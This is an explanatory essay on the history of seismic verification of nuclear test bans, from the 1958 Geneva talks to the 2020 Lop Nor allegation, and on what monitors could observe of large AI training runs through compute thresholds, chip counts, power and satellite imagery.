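# Seismic monitoring of nuclear test bans as a model for verifying AI agreements

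## Why did the 1963 treaty leave underground nuclear tests legal?

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests uses seismographs, instruments that record ground movements, to find underground nuclear explosions and tell them from earthquakes. Governments first argued seriously over it in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began to negotiate a complete ban on testing. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban that left underground tests legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which covers those as well, followed in 1996. An agreement to limit the largest training runs, the computations that produce artificial intelligence models, would raise a similar problem because each party would want to know whether the others were secretly breaking it.

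Fallout prompted the demand for a ban. In 1954 the 15-megaton American Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat; one man died and several fell seriously ill. Physicians and biologists warned that atmospheric testing would spread a genetic hazard around the world. Many supporters also hoped that a ban would slow the arms race and keep more countries from acquiring the bomb. Moving tests underground addressed only the fallout. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton (kt, thousands of tonnes of TNT) device, beneath the Nevada Test Site, and all the radioactive products stayed in the rock. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) calls it the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. It was the only one on record when experts met the next summer to work out how to police a ban.

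### Detection and identification

Distant observers can detect an explosion in the air by its sound, its radio pulse and the debris that winds carry across borders. They can detect a deep, sealed underground explosion only by its seismic waves. In the 1950s seismologists relied almost entirely on the fastest of these, the P-wave, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. They used its arrival times at several stations to locate its source, and the size of the ground motion, corrected for distance, to calculate a magnitude. Each whole unit of magnitude represents a tenfold increase in ground motion.

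Recording an event (detection) is easier than establishing what kind of event it was (identification), because about ten earthquakes a day send out waves comparable to Rainier's. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, first announced that seismographs had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, citing a record from Alaska. But over 24 hours that record showed many pulses of about the same size, and someone who didn't already know when the bomb had gone off would have had little reason to pick the right one.

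The experts of 1958 accepted only one method for telling explosions from earthquakes, which they called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, towards some stations and away from others, so the ground should drop first at some of them. A clear initial drop at one station therefore proves an earthquake, but recording only upward motion does not prove an explosion, because the stations that would have recorded a drop may be too noisy or may not exist. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the 1958 talks that the CIA later released, that nobody could identify even a large deep explosion without visiting the site, because the state responsible could always call it an earthquake.

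### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. The size of the monitoring network they were designing depended on the smallest explosion they wanted it to identify. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 staffed monitoring stations, called control posts. He spaced them to detect the sound of explosions in the atmosphere and meant to leave underground tests to the seismic stations that countries already had. The Western experts objected that a state running its own stations could disguise its explosions as earthquakes, because an operator could switch a few wires and make the ground's first movement appear as downward instead of upward.

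Two American physicists started from a stricter requirement, a clear first motion at five different stations for 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more. That would have taken about 650 posts, which Fedorov said his government could not accept. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This smaller network would identify 90% of events at 5 kt but only a small share at 1 kt. Both sides agreed to recommend it.

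Inspectors would still have to investigate the remaining tenth. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these unidentified events a year at 5 kt or more, while the Americans expected about 100. Inspectors would search the area for recent shafts, tunnels and signs of test equipment. According to Scoville, they might eventually have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The conference did not settle who would send them. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

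All these percentages rested on one small explosion in one kind of rock. They lasted less than five months.

### Hardtack II and the rival formulas

In October 1958, just before treaty negotiations opened and a testing moratorium began, the United States conducted another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II. Two underground shots, Logan at 5 kt and Blanca at about 20 kt, produced seismic records good enough to check the Geneva estimates. On 5 January 1959, the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyen Tsarapkin, that the recommended network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kt, not at 5 kt.

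This followed from two corrections by American seismologists. They had concluded that the best stations near Rainier had overstated its magnitude, and they lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. Because small earthquakes far outnumber larger ones, even this small reduction meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion of a given yield. They had also found that first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise to be readable, not twice as large, as the experts had assumed. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could pass for 5 kt explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Later science showed that these figures were far too high, but no one could prove it in 1959.

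The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data. When its scientists did meet the Americans, in November and December 1959, the two groups could not agree on what the data meant. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, drew on the verbatim records and found that each scientist's position matched his nationality without exception. The Soviet side complained that the American seismograph did not meet the 1958 specification. It also wanted to leave out stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 km from the shots, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. From the same handful of explosions they drew two different relations between magnitude *M* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

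- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For 1 kt the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists expected 4.2. The Americans therefore counted 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as large as a 1 kt explosion. The Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000, and the 1958 experts had estimated 10,000.

Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and he judged the American worries genuine. Some of the Soviet objections had merit. Richards and Zavales dismiss the dispute over instruments but consider the one over distant stations substantive. They add that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the Logan and Blanca tests were calibrated to measure magnitude.

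In January 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), an American group under Lloyd Berkner, proposed arrays of 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, about 35 for every main post. With those in place the network could have identified most earthquakes down to the equivalent of 1 kt. But much of the lost confidence could be regained only by putting far more monitoring equipment on Soviet soil.

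### Decoupling

Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out how a state might hide a test. When a bomb goes off in tightly packed rock, the pressure crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outwards, which drives a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is much lower, so the rock springs back and the waves that leave it are far weaker. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a network able to detect 1 kt might miss 300 kt, or twenty Hiroshima bombs. Berkner's panel, reporting again in March 1959, thought that a factor of about ten was more likely, depending on the rock, in which case the same network would miss only 10 kt.

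Part of the gap arose because the factor of 300 combined the effect of the cavity with the difference between two rocks. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* compares a calculated 1.7 kt shot in a salt cavity with the real Rainier shot, which took place in tuff, a volcanic rock. Project Cowboy isolated the cavity's effect by testing only in salt. In a Louisiana salt mine, its scientists set off chemical charges of 20 pounds to a ton in pairs, one in a spherical cavity and one packed into the salt. The final report on *Project Cowboy* gives a theoretical prediction of 132 for these pairs. The tests supported the principle that a cavity reduces seismic waves, and one way of extrapolating the measurements gave factors of 40 to 100.

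The increase from 132 to 300 is a factor of 2.3, close to the factor of about 2.5 by which American scientists then expected signals from tuff to exceed those from salt. Gnome, a 3 kt shot in New Mexico salt, contradicted that expectation in December 1961 by producing larger signals than the 5 kt Logan shot had in tuff. Even so, Romney still gave Congress a factor of 200 in March 1963.

American scientists did not measure the effect with a nuclear explosion until 1966, three years after the treaty, when they fired the Sterling shot in the cavity that an earlier explosion, Salmon, had left in a Mississippi salt dome. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes the experiment. Comparing the two explosions gave a factor of about 72, so Latter had overestimated the effect fourfold and Berkner's panel had underestimated it by an even larger factor.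 The physics was sound, but a suitable cavity was hard to build, and a country hiding a test would have had to build one in secret. American planners had budgeted a year and $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a shot of just 0.1 kt, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

The theory harmed the Geneva talks more than its practical promise warranted. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, presented it there with Latter in 1959 and recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money inventing ways around it.

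### A threshold and a quota

In February 1960 the United States tried to avoid the problem by proposing to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it then estimated at roughly 19 or 20 kt, and to inspect about 30% of the unidentified events above that limit. It expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. Within six weeks the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit, on condition that everyone also suspend smaller underground tests. It did not accept the inspection quota, and by 1961 it was offering three inspections.

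Soviet leaders saw inspection as a licence to spy, and they had reason to be wary. In May 1960, a study for the US Department of Defense assumed that installing 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would require large American-built airfields there, though officials disowned the study within weeks. Soviet negotiators also held that governments should settle the number of inspections politically. This was reasonable too, because the technical estimate of doubtful seismic events had risen from 20 a year to as many as 3,000 within months. A state that let seismologists' estimates set the number of inspections would have signed without knowing how many it was accepting.

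American officials believed that the Soviet Union, a more closed society than the United States, could prepare and carry out tests without anyone talking, and so gain a lead over a country that kept its word. Events in 1961 strengthened this belief. On 1 September the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium with its largest series of tests so far, which it had plainly been preparing for some time, and a panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research had been done during the moratorium. The episode showed that a promise without monitoring gave little warning before it was broken, though it did not prove that the Soviet Union would test in secret, since it had announced the resumption openly.

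Research then changed the estimates again, this time in favour of a ban. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that American officials had usually expected 60 to 100 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75. Vela, the large seismic research programme that followed the Berkner report, cut this to between 10 and 15. The 12 to 20 inspections the United States had earlier demanded would have covered practically every one of them. But in March 1962 the United States had dropped the threshold and asked for a ban on tests of every size. Counting smaller events raised the number of unidentified ones to between 50 and 75.

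### Seven against three, twice

In the last round of negotiations, the two sides disagreed about the number of inspections per year and the number of monitoring stations. By coincidence, in early 1963 the United States wanted seven of each and the Soviet Union offered three.

| | Inspections a year in the USSR: US position | Soviet position | Stations in the USSR: US position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
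| 1960–61 | 20 | 3 | 21 staffed posts | 15 staffed posts |
| Late 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 | 8–10 staffed posts | 3 "black boxes" |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2–3 | 7 "black boxes" | 3 "black boxes" |

The "black boxes" were sealed, automatic seismic stations. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested them in September 1962 at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences on science and world affairs. The stations would not need foreign staff living in the host country, and the seals would protect their records from tampering by the host. In December the Soviet Union proposed using them in place of both international supervision of stations and on-site inspection. The Western governments replied that the black boxes could reduce the need for inspections but not remove it.

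Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections in a letter to President Kennedy dated 19 December 1962, but the offer rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had called two to four inspections sufficient, but Dean said he had named only eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also privately urged Fedorov to come back with a small number so that talks could restart. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three because he thought that would secure an agreement. When the Americans lowered their demand only to seven, he felt betrayed and unable to ask his colleagues for more.

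Wiesner thought five inspections a year, midway between the two sides' figures, would be enough, but Jacobson and Stein suspect that the disagreement went deeper than the number. Soviet negotiators would not discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted their number, and the Americans would not fix a number until they knew how inspections would work. These details mattered. An earlier Soviet proposal would have limited inspectors to 200 square kilometres around the estimated location of an event, and for the Gnome shot that area would have missed the actual site. William Foster, the American disarmament chief, pointed out that a country would hold back one or two inspections until the end of the year, so a quota of three could leave only one for most of the year.

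Seven inspections would have covered 9 to 14% of the 50 to 75 doubtful events, and three would have covered 4 to 6%. Nobody knows how much either number would have deterred secret tests. The two governments were negotiating the number of inspections, but neither had measured how effective an inspection would be. Vela scientists told Congress in March 1963 that an inspection had some chance of identifying an underground explosion but that they could not say how large a chance, and nobody had yet tried the techniques in a field exercise.

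### The partial ban

Kennedy wanted more than three inspections, and Khrushchev would not allow as many as seven. The Senate, where a treaty needed 67 votes, made a compromise even harder. In May 1963 the staff of Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 votes for a complete ban with seven inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought seven were too few to deter cheating. They also objected to banning tests too small for anyone to detect, since the United States would obey such a rule and the Soviet Union might not. Some opponents simply wanted to keep testing. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections.

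A ban that left out underground tests avoided all this. President Eisenhower had suggested one for the atmosphere in 1959, and the Western powers had proposed a fuller draft in August 1962. The Soviet Union refused both times because American testing would continue underground. In June 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and soon afterwards he declared that his government "will not open its doors to NATO intelligence agents". On 2 July he accepted a partial ban and, for the first time, did not ask for an accompanying pause in underground testing. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, the Americans tried once more for a complete ban. They had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy.

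The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has five short articles and no verification clause. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It bans them anywhere else, including underground, only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the testing state. That wording matched what other countries could observe from outside. Each government would rely on its own monitoring from outside the other's territory, known as national technical means, and none had to admit inspectors.

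The Joint Chiefs would support the treaty only if, among other conditions, the United States ran an extensive programme of underground tests, and Kennedy promised the Senate in writing that this programme would go ahead. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

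## How good did test-ban monitoring become, and what can it still not settle?

Test-ban monitoring became far better than the pessimists of 1959 expected. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody built the network designed at Geneva. Richards and Zavales estimate that with that network, seismologists could have monitored down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, a tenfold improvement on what American officials had asked for. In his testimony, Romney put the number of doubtful Soviet and Chinese events at 100 to 500 a year, but it turned out to be approximately zero.

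His errors all made monitoring look harder than it was. He counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide at magnitude 4 or above, but the real figure is nearer 7,500. He expected the Geneva network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but seismologists now expect a sparser network to reach 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated how strongly an explosion in Soviet rock would shake the ground, so he assumed it would have to be distinguished from small, common earthquakes instead of larger, rarer ones.

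### Comparing two kinds of wave

First motion, the only method the experts of 1958 accepted, worked poorly. P-waves often emerge gradually from the background noise, so nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down. Seismologists found a better method by also looking at other waves.

P-waves are body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and vibrate about once a second. Surface waves travel along the outside, and each one takes about 20 seconds to pass a distant station. Seismologists calculate a separate magnitude from each kind, written *m*b for body waves and *M*s for surface waves. An explosion is a brief push from a small space and puts much less energy into the slow surface waves than an earthquake's slip along a fault does. If two shallow events have the same *m*b but one has a much lower *M*s, that one is probably an explosion.

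The evidence came just too late for the negotiators of the partial ban. In June 1963, a month before they initialled it, Brune and others published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions of similar short-period strength. A later American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude (*M*s) of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (*m*b) would have reached about 6.1. In Nevada the average difference in *M*s was smaller, 0.8 of a magnitude unit or about sixfold, but by 1971 the method could separate explosions from earthquakes there below *m*b 4.

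Most earthquakes don't need this comparison. Sykes and others found that 90% of events at *m*b 4.5 or above could be ruled out as explosions because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. Comparing the two magnitudes identified all the rest. The doubtful events that governments had haggled over in 1963 had largely disappeared, at least at that size.

The comparison fails when the surface waves are too weak to measure. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) applied it to events around Lop Nor, China's test site, using an array of seismometers in Norway. A large explosion of May 1992 and an earthquake had similar *m*b values but very different surface waves, so they were easy to tell apart. For a small aftershock of the earthquake, the array could not measure any surface waves.

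### One magnitude, three yields

Knowing that an event was an explosion does not tell a monitor how large it was. The magnitude limit of 4.75 that the United States proposed in 1960 corresponds to a different yield in each of these formulas. Romney was apparently using the first one at the time; the other two come from later research:

| Source of formula | Relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y* (kt) | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
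|---|---|---|
| Romney, 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | about 19 kt |
| Nevada, wet tuff, 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kt |

For Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, the calculation is (4.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 0.4, and 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5. Results differ between sites because the rock around a device affects how much of its energy becomes seismic waves, and the rock those waves travel through weakens them by different amounts.

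If the 1960 limit had become law, the United States could have tested up to about 10 kt in Nevada, but the Soviet Union only up to 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk. Neither government knew this. One hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those from 5 kt in Nevada. Albert Latter refused to accept the report because it came without confirming details. A limit on a measurable quantity can look equal but restrict two states very differently if the quantity is only a proxy for what they care about.

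The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, avoided this by limiting yield itself to 150 kt. But each side still had to infer the other's yields from magnitudes. A lawful 150 kt test produces a magnitude of about 6.1 by the Semipalatinsk formula, and an analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kt. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites but disagreed about the size of the correction. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

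The two governments tried to settle the matter in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The United States favoured CORRTEX, which determined the yield by timing how fast the shock wave crushed a cable lowered into a hole near the device. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement. The experiment served both, because a yield measured on the spot lets seismologists calibrate the signals from that site. A new protocol in 1990 provided for both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

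### Twenty years of practice

Verifying a worldwide ban meant monitoring more than two calibrated test sites, and scientists had been preparing for that since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to design and test an international exchange of seismic data. The group's mandate sensibly kept it from judging whether such an exchange would be good enough to verify a ban. Richards and Zavales trace much of the trouble in the early talks to officials who asked scientists what was technically possible and then drew them into deciding the political question of what was acceptable.

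The group ran three worldwide trials. In the first, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements that their staff had read from seismograms. The second, in 1991, added the recordings themselves. In the third, which began in January 1995 during the CTBT negotiations, stations sent data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington. Its planners proposed about 20 arrays and 30 single stations, which they expected to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 or 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. The negotiators could watch this network operate, whereas the 1958 experts had designed theirs on the evidence of one explosion.

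### What the 1996 treaty provides

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, with no lower limit. Its negotiators understood this to include any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, so the treaty forbids far more than any seismograph can find. It gives the job of monitoring to the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 337 facilities when complete:

- 170 seismic stations, 50 of which send data continuously while the other 120 supply it on request
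- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the oceans
- 60 infrasound stations, which record very low-pitched sound in the air
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and in some cases gases, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples

An International Data Centre in Vienna processes the data, and every party has equal access to them. The centre can screen out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to the states. The organisation therefore doesn't have to rule that a member has broken the treaty, but no one has the authority to settle a dispute over what the data show.

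Inspection is the treaty's last resort. A party may request one based on data from the IMS, its own national technical means, or both, though it should first try to resolve the matter with the suspected state. An Executive Council of 51 states then has 96 hours to decide, and approval requires 30 votes. The suspected state has no veto, but 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The treaty sets no annual quota for inspections, and its voting rule falls between the Western and Soviet positions of 1958.

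The inspectors should arrive within six days of the request, since some of the evidence fades quickly. Aftershocks die away, and the radioactive gases that may seep from an explosion decay. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37 has one of 35 days. The team may have up to 40 members in the country, not counting extra staff for drilling. It may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction, for 60 days, which may be extended by 70. It can drill only if a majority of the council approves. The host may restrict access to small sensitive sites, and the council may make a state pay for a frivolous request.

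None of these inspection rules is in force. In February 2026 the treaty's organisation in Vienna, CTBTO (2026), reported 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The monitoring network operates anyway, with 307 of its 337 facilities certified. It is vulnerable because host states run the stations on their own territory. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department, in a 2020 report, accused China of blocking the organisation's access to its seismic data.

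The organisation also practises inspections that it does not yet have the power to carry out. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts took part in an exercise in Namibia, the third of its kind after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Staff shipped in some 150 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors searched for planted sites across about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's maximum, as Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. Other participants played the inspected state and the states requesting the inspection. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. This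 is progress since 1963, when nobody had tried out an inspection in the field. But the exercise had a cooperative host and planted evidence, so it is a weak test of how a team would fare against a state with something to hide.

### North Korea

North Korea has carried out six underground tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. More than 20 IMS seismic stations detected even the first, which was under 1 kt, although the network was still far from complete. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The xenon mattered because seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. The network detected no such gas from the larger 2009 test.

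The tests also exposed a flaw in the standard method of identification, which compares *M*s with *m*b. Their surface waves were unusually strong for explosions, so the early tests plotted close to earthquakes. Seismologists identified these as explosions mainly from closer stations, where the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, the slower body waves that shake rock from side to side. An explosion tends to produce less of this sideways motion than an earthquake.

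Measuring the yields has gone less well. North Korea's 2017 test registered magnitude 6.3. UC Santa Cruz says published estimates of its yield range from 30 to 300 kt, while the US intelligence community reportedly settled on 140 kt. Nobody outside North Korea has an explosion of known yield from that mountain to compare it with. The tests have also left monitors with more seismic events to classify. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, reports 1,399 local earthquakes since the tests began.

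North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and announced them. The tests show that the IMS works, but they are weak evidence about whether it would detect a small test that a state was trying to hide.

### Lop Nor, 22 June 2020

That harder case arose on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to conceal it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its CTBT obligations. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

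On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, disclosed the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 km away. Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or mining. He would not say whether the United States had other intelligence, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

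The signal was very small. China's known underground tests at Lop Nor had magnitudes between about 4.5 and 6.5, as Waldhauser records, so this event moved the ground less than a fiftieth as much as the weakest of them. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the P-waves strong compared with the S-waves, as in an explosion. But it had only one good station, and a natural earthquake can look the same from a single station, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Before Yeaw's disclosure, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis had searched publicly available seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the site, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

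The possible yield is just as uncertain. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, while NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told reporters it might be tens of tons. The formulas given earlier produce a similar spread for magnitude 2.75, about 5 tonnes with the Semipalatinsk formula and about 36 with the Nevada one, though researchers fitted both to far larger explosions.

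Those figures assume that nobody muffled the explosion. A 2012 report by the US National Academies estimated that decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nor, compared with 70 in salt. Given NORSAR's range, a decoupled explosion could have had a true yield of about 60 to 600 tonnes. The same report considered explosions below 100 tonnes useful for safety tests and simple low-yield devices, and those between 100 tonnes and 1 kt useful for improving weapon designs. But this calculation does not show that a cavity existed. A state can attribute any weak signal to a muffled test, and the United States has published no evidence that this one came from such a test.

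On 6 February the CTBTO said that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Osugi finds the change unexplained, but the statements are compatible, because the network had detected the events without being able to identify them. The CTBTO says the IMS can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that. The experts of 1958 worried about the same gap between detection and identification, at much higher yields.

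Small events of this kind are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of IMS data using waveform cross-correlation, which searches recordings for signals resembling those of past events. He found 30 candidate events in the area around Lop Nor, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had listed one. Most occurred during working hours and near known centres of activity, which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov did not single out the disputed signal, and analysts had not checked his automatic results. Even so, the study makes a faint signal on that day less remarkable. It also shows that better processing could lower the detection threshold without new stations.

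*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Thomas, 2026) reports that two jolts close together in time can come from an explosion and the later collapse of its cavity, or just from earthquakes. A collapse would happen at the site of the explosion, but the coordinates the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 km apart. Osugi also puts them well over 100 km from the test site. Locations for such weak signals are rough, so neither distance rules out a test, but neither supports the American claim of a test.

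The public evidence does not prove the charge, and Yeaw is far more confident than data from one station can justify. The United States is still trying to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate one (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

Floyd responded to the dispute by saying that the treaty has ways of investigating smaller explosions, but that nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have helped. However, the two published locations were too far apart to fit inside one inspection area, so the requesting state would have had to choose between them or narrow them down first. By the time the United States made its accusation, more than five years later, any xenon and argon would have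 decayed. The longer-lived traces of a contained explosion would still be in the rock, but inspectors could reach them only by drilling in the right place.

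## What could monitors observe of a large AI training run?

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, so monitors have much longer to notice it than an underground explosion, which is over in an instant. But they can learn less about it from a distance, because it produces no signal like a seismic wave, which crosses borders and carries information about its source.

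No international agreement limits training runs yet. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

### What an agreement would limit

The usual proposal is to limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to a United Nations advisory brief (2025), leading models need enormous amounts of compute, and the machines that supply it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The machines are also hard to make in secret, because one company, ASML, builds all the equipment for printing the finest circuits and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

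Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts the proxy with reservations. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, the most capable models tend to be the ones trained at the largest scale.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, of which four name a threshold, all published in 2025. The strictest would ban runs a thousand times smaller than the two most permissive would, and would monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards. A simple formula shows what such numbers mean in hardware:

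chips needed = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × duration)

A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, meaning it achieves 40% of that speed in practice, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A training run of 10^26 operations over that period therefore needs about 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling, they draw about 45 MW. Spreading the same run over 360 days reduces this to about 8,000 chips and 11 MW.

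| Threshold (FLOP) | Who has used or proposed it | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in one 2025 proposal | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 | Ban in one 2025 proposal, licensing in two | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 | Temporary US reporting rule, 2023 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^27 | Ban in two 2025 proposals | 320,000 | 450 MW |

These inputs are illustrative but realistic. The speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip researchers often use as a unit. For power, data from the research group Epoch AI, republished on a Globaia map, list an Atlanta site with 12,448 chips, mostly H100s, and a peak of 17.3 MW, or about 1.4 kW per chip.

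The same 90-day run would need considerably more chips if they were older. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the published peak of Nvidia's A100, from 2020, as 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in a number format common for training. The run would need about 103,000 A100s. Each faster generation of chips reduces the number that monitors have to find.

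### Finding the site

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Such a site usually has large cooling towers beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have them. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample, though intelligence agencies may do better.

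A 10 MW site could perform 2 to 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, depending on how much power each chip needs. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27, but a run just above 10^24 could take place in an ordinary-looking building. A developer can also halve the size of the site by doubling the length of the run, a complication that nuclear monitors never faced.

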